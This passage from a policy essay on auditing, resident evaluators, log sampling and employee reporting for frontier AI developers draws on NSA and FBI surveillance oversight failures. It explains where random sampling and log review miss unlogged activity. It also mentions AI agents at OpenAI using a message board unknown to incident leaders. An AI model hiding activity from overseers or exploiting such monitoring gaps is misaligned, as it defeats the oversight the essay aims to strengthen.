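| Developers covered | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the law's framework and disclosure rules | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether the safeguards are adequate |
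| Who chooses | Developer | Developer | Developer, from a licensed pool |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Developer, under funding rules still to be written |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Status | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Bill, in committee as of September 2026 | Same bill |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, with no later action as of September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. On 19 November, three more House members published an outline for a bipartisan AI safety bill, announced in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

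If the FRONTIER Act passes, the Illinois audits may never start. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk, and names the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets.

An audit would probably have caught the unsupported claims in FBI applications years earlier, since the inspector general found them by comparing the applications with their files. But an audit might well have missed the FBI's participants filter. An auditor who checks whether an organization follows its own rules tends to accept the definitions in those rules, and the FBI's definition of a query excluded use of the filter. The licensed verifiers would be better able to object because they could call the rules themselves inadequate.

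The word "audit" also covers very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. It found in January that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lacked standard features of audits in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. METR later had a good deal of that information during its stay at Anthropic, but its six days at OpenAI would probably rank near the bottom of the scale.

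The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. METR acknowledged a similar concern even though it took no payment. Both measures forbid the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and forbid payment that depends on the result. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could also lose its license if it passed models with inadequate safeguards, and would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. But the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one.

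ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a better approach, in which government examiners would do most of the checking at first, accredit private verifiers, and later assign some audits themselves instead of letting the company choose every auditor. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that no independent private market for this work exists yet. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter that supports the FRONTIER Act, expects the bill to create one by attracting former AI company engineers and insurance veterans, who would compete on their track records. That may happen eventually, but a new verifier has no track record, so starting with government examiners seems safer for the first few years. The government would still have to recruit from the same small pool of people as the private verifiers.

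Auditors also create a security risk, because each one could leak trade secrets or help a thief reach a model's weights. Both measures let developers ban note-taking and require auditors to work on site, which seems a fair trade-off. The Illinois redaction rules are more troubling. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the audit. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials see a verifier's full report and supporting material.

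### Evaluators inside companies

Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices can notice things that a visiting auditor might miss because nobody planned to check them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would place evaluators inside frontier developers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a plan from the same month, would also place evaluators there, following the model of federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories instead of waiting for a weapon to misfire.

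The surveillance record supports the idea of a resident evaluator. Justice Department lawyers discovered the NSA's alert list by asking a question at a briefing, and learned about the participants filter through contact with people who used the FBI's system. Someone there every day would have had many more such chances. At OpenAI, a resident evaluator might have heard about the agents' message board in June 2026, when on-call staff knew about it but the leaders responsible for incidents did not. The errors about Carter Page would have been harder to catch this way, since an evaluator would have had to read that particular case file.

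Permanent coverage of every frontier developer would be expensive. METR needed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to answer one question about one company. Covering them all would take dozens of people with skills that the same companies pay very well for.

Evaluators who work inside a developer may also come to see things as its staff do, or hope for a job there. A government could pay the evaluators itself, move them between companies every year or two, and make them wait before working for a developer they had supervised. The waiting period would deter some good candidates, but an evaluator who is seeking a job with the developer is worse than no evaluator, because the public will assume that somebody is checking the developer's work.

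Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion that Anthropic is shaping rules to suit itself has some basis. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in October much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But Amodei's November proposals include outside testing and a government power to block risky training, which would bind Anthropic too.

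Evaluators need some power of that kind behind them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a plan for mandatory federal tests before release. Under the plan, the testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed a deadline. A developer would then have little to fear from an understaffed agency. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only on a new finding.

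### Samples that the overseer draws

In 2011 the NSA drew its own sample of upstream collection and examined a tenth of it until Judge Bates objected. An overseer could instead pick entries at random from a complete log and read the full records behind them. It would need to read fairly few records.

Suppose that one record in 1,000 contains a violation. The chance that a random record is clean is 0.999, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, the overseer needs that figure to be at most 0.05:

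- 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

So 2,995 records are enough, or about 3,000. The number is practically the same whether the log has one million entries or 500 million. If reviewers recognize only half of the violations they read, they need about 6,000 records. At ten minutes each, 3,000 records would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, although the transcript of a long AI task can take much longer to review.

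Random sampling would have caught the FBI's biggest batch searches, which auditors who visited only selected offices could miss. FBI staff ran about 3.1 million queries on one system in 2017. If these included the search for 70,000 identifiers of people with access to FBI buildings, that search made up 2.3 percent of the log, and a random sample of 3,000 queries would have contained about 68 from it. An auditor would almost certainly have noticed 68 queries with the same justification.

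Random samples are poor at finding rare disasters. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four serious break-ins. If each break-in appeared in only one transcript, a reviewer would have had to sample more than half of them at random to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. To find events like these, an overseer needs an automated search of every transcript and needs to choose what the search looks for.

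Reviewers can't find unlogged activity by sampling or searching a log. The participants filter created no entries of its own, so a reviewer could not have found one, whether they read 3,000 entries or all of them. A sample with no violations would have justified concluding that violations were rare among logged searches, but a judge could easily have taken it to mean that they were rare overall.

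The overseer therefore has to test whether the log is complete by comparing it with a record kept for another purpose. If a database delivered messages 10,000 times in a day and logged queries account for 9,000 of those deliveries, the overseer should ask about the other 1,000. At an AI company, the overseer could compare the computing power the company's machines used with the training runs and tests on its list. This should reveal a large unlisted run, though not a small one.

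Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would start too late without records made as events happen and truly independent checks. The bill would require developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but its record-keeping clause does not require developers to log what their models do. The Commerce Department could perhaps add a logging requirement when it writes the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

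Companies will object that their logs contain customers' conversations and valuable code. That is a good reason to require reviewers to read the logs on site, and perhaps to start with logs from internal deployment, where most of the data is the company's own and outsiders have no other way to check.

### Definitions tested on the running system

Even a complete log of "queries" is useless if the definition of "query" excludes the searches that matter. The overseer could pick the few terms that the reporting duties depend on and ask engineers to show, on the live system, what each one includes.

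In 2006 a judge could have asked an NSA engineer to show which numbers the software was comparing with that day's phone records, and which of those had passed the suspicion test. The engineer could have done this without deciding what "archived data" meant. A similar demonstration would probably have exposed the upstream bundles and the participants filter. It would not have helped with the FBI's search for 19,000 campaign donors, which everyone agreed was a query.

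A regulator could take an AI company's 50 most serious internal alerts from the past quarter and ask the company which ones it considers critical safety incidents and why it excluded the rest. The regulator would then attach the answers to the rule as worked examples. If a new tool or legal opinion would change one of the answers, the company would have to report that before relying on the tool or opinion.

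The current proposals solve only part of the problem. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act make a developer publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its safety framework, but a company can change what a phrase means in practice without changing the text. OpenAI's dispute over "long-range autonomy" was about how to interpret existing wording. The FRONTIER Act improves on the state laws by counting a theft of model weights or a "loss of control" as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. That would arguably have covered the Hugging Face breach, but the bill does not define loss of control.

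Definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Worked examples should be quicker, because officials can decide one case without deciding all the others. Company lawyers may worry that an engineer's mistake will create liability. They could attend the demonstration and correct mistakes within a few days without penalty, as long as the engineer answers first.

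### An adviser who can open inquiries

Somebody has to decide which terms and tools to test. The FISA Court's amici cannot make that decision, because the court decides when to call them and what they may address. A technical adviser with a permanent post could choose what to test without waiting for a judge, inspect systems through a read-only account, and question engineers.

When the NSA reported in 2015 that two of its systems held data it should have deleted, an adviser could have checked its other systems. An adviser could also have used what the court learned about one agency to check another. After Collyer criticized the default setting in the NSA's search tools in 2017, no one at the court had the job of asking whether the FBI's software had the same fault.

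The FRONTIER Act could give AI regulators something close to this power. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could order an extra assessment of a very large developer "at any time", for example after an incident or to check a verifier's findings. ARI would let the government direct examinations "for cause". That wording may be too narrow if it requires grounds for suspicion, because the NSA's reports on the alert list gave the judges no such grounds. An adviser should be able to pick some subjects at random.

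Developers will object that the adviser is searching without specific grounds for suspicion, and the adviser's account would be an attractive target for spies. A regulator can limit both problems by capping the number of inquiries per year, restricting the account to the company's premises and logging everything the adviser opens. Finding the adviser may be harder. The FISA Court struggled to recruit even five amici with the right clearances and experience, and far fewer people understand both frontier models and the law. A regulator might do better to hire a small team with mixed skills than to look for one person with all of them.

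### A duty to correct old statements

The FISA Court had a rule on correcting false statements, but the NSA still repeated a false description of the alert list for more than two years, apparently because the people who wrote the reports did not know what the engineers knew.

A better rule would treat the company as knowing whatever its responsible engineers know. The company would then have a reason to show its engineers what it has told the regulator. An engineer who runs each system would also have to confirm the company's factual claims about it once a year. FBI agents signed similar confirmations under the Woods procedures without checking properly, so the overseer should test some of them. These checks could have exposed the false description in 2007, when the NSA had been running the list for about a year.

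Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, a developer that learns more about an incident "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. The text also copies California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, including its good-faith exception. The FRONTIER Act makes the verifier responsible for corrections. If the verifier concludes that a very large developer's earlier account of its response to an assessment is no longer accurate, it must report this within seven days. This is useful, but the verifier has to discover the inaccuracy first, and the developer's own staff will often know sooner.

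Heavy penalties could make people less willing to admit mistakes. The law can avoid much of this by imposing no fine for an honest error that the company corrects promptly, and by increasing the fine for each day of delay after a responsible employee learns of the error. A company would then save money by reporting errors early. It might also try to keep its engineers from learning what it had told the regulator, so the yearly confirmation has to be compulsory.

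### Protected reports from employees

Five NSA employees received the false reports about the alert list and may have known enough to recognize the errors. If one of them had noticed, a protected line to the court could have ended the violation in 2006. Such a line costs little to run. But employees can only report false statements they have seen, so this remedy also works much better if engineers can read what their employer has told the regulator.

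Employees are most useful for reporting problems that an auditor has no reason to look for. An FBI agent who knew about Page's relationship with another agency could have revealed an omission that nobody could detect by reading the application. Protecting employees who report problems would not have helped with the unauthorized call records at first, because nobody at the NSA seems to have noticed them.

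Illinois copies California's protections for employees, which don't cover a programmer who sees something alarming that the company isn't required to report. It also lets employees who manage safety risks use the Attorney General's existing hotline for workplace complaints. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no protection for employees, though the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially.

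A legislature could close the gap by protecting everyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, when they report a safety concern in good faith. Developers might worry that a resentful employee would use safety as a pretext to hand over trade secrets, so the protection could cover only disclosures to the regulator, which has to keep them confidential. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and the regulator will need staff to sort them, but this is easier than discovering an unlogged tool without a tip.

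### Publication deadlines with consequences

The government missed the deadline for publishing the FISA Court's March 2026 ruling on filter tools, and this had no automatic consequence. It was 72 days late when EPIC sued. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each verifier's report, and could be fined up to $1 million for each day it was late. A developer that was 72 days late could owe up to $72 million.

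Fines make less sense against an intelligence agency, which would pay them with public money. Congress could make the court's approval lapse instead, but few members would vote to end surveillance of terrorists over a missed deadline, and the agencies know that. A more credible consequence would be for the court to publish its own redacted version after the deadline. The government should be able to keep particular passages secret by giving a reason for each one, because judges are not experts in what a foreign spy could learn from them.

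Faster publication would not have directly revealed a violation that the judges did not know about, but it might have helped with upstream collection. If the government's early descriptions of single "communications" had been public, an internet engineer could have pointed out that webmail often arrives in bundles. Faster publication would also have let people argue about the bulk collection of phone records years before Snowden's leak.

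A company can also meet a deadline with a document that is mostly redacted, as METR's assessment of Anthropic's research was. The FRONTIER Act sensibly requires developers to describe and justify their redactions. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the original. Unfixed software flaws should stay secret, but that reason for redaction expires once they are fixed, and the bill sets no date for revisiting old redactions.
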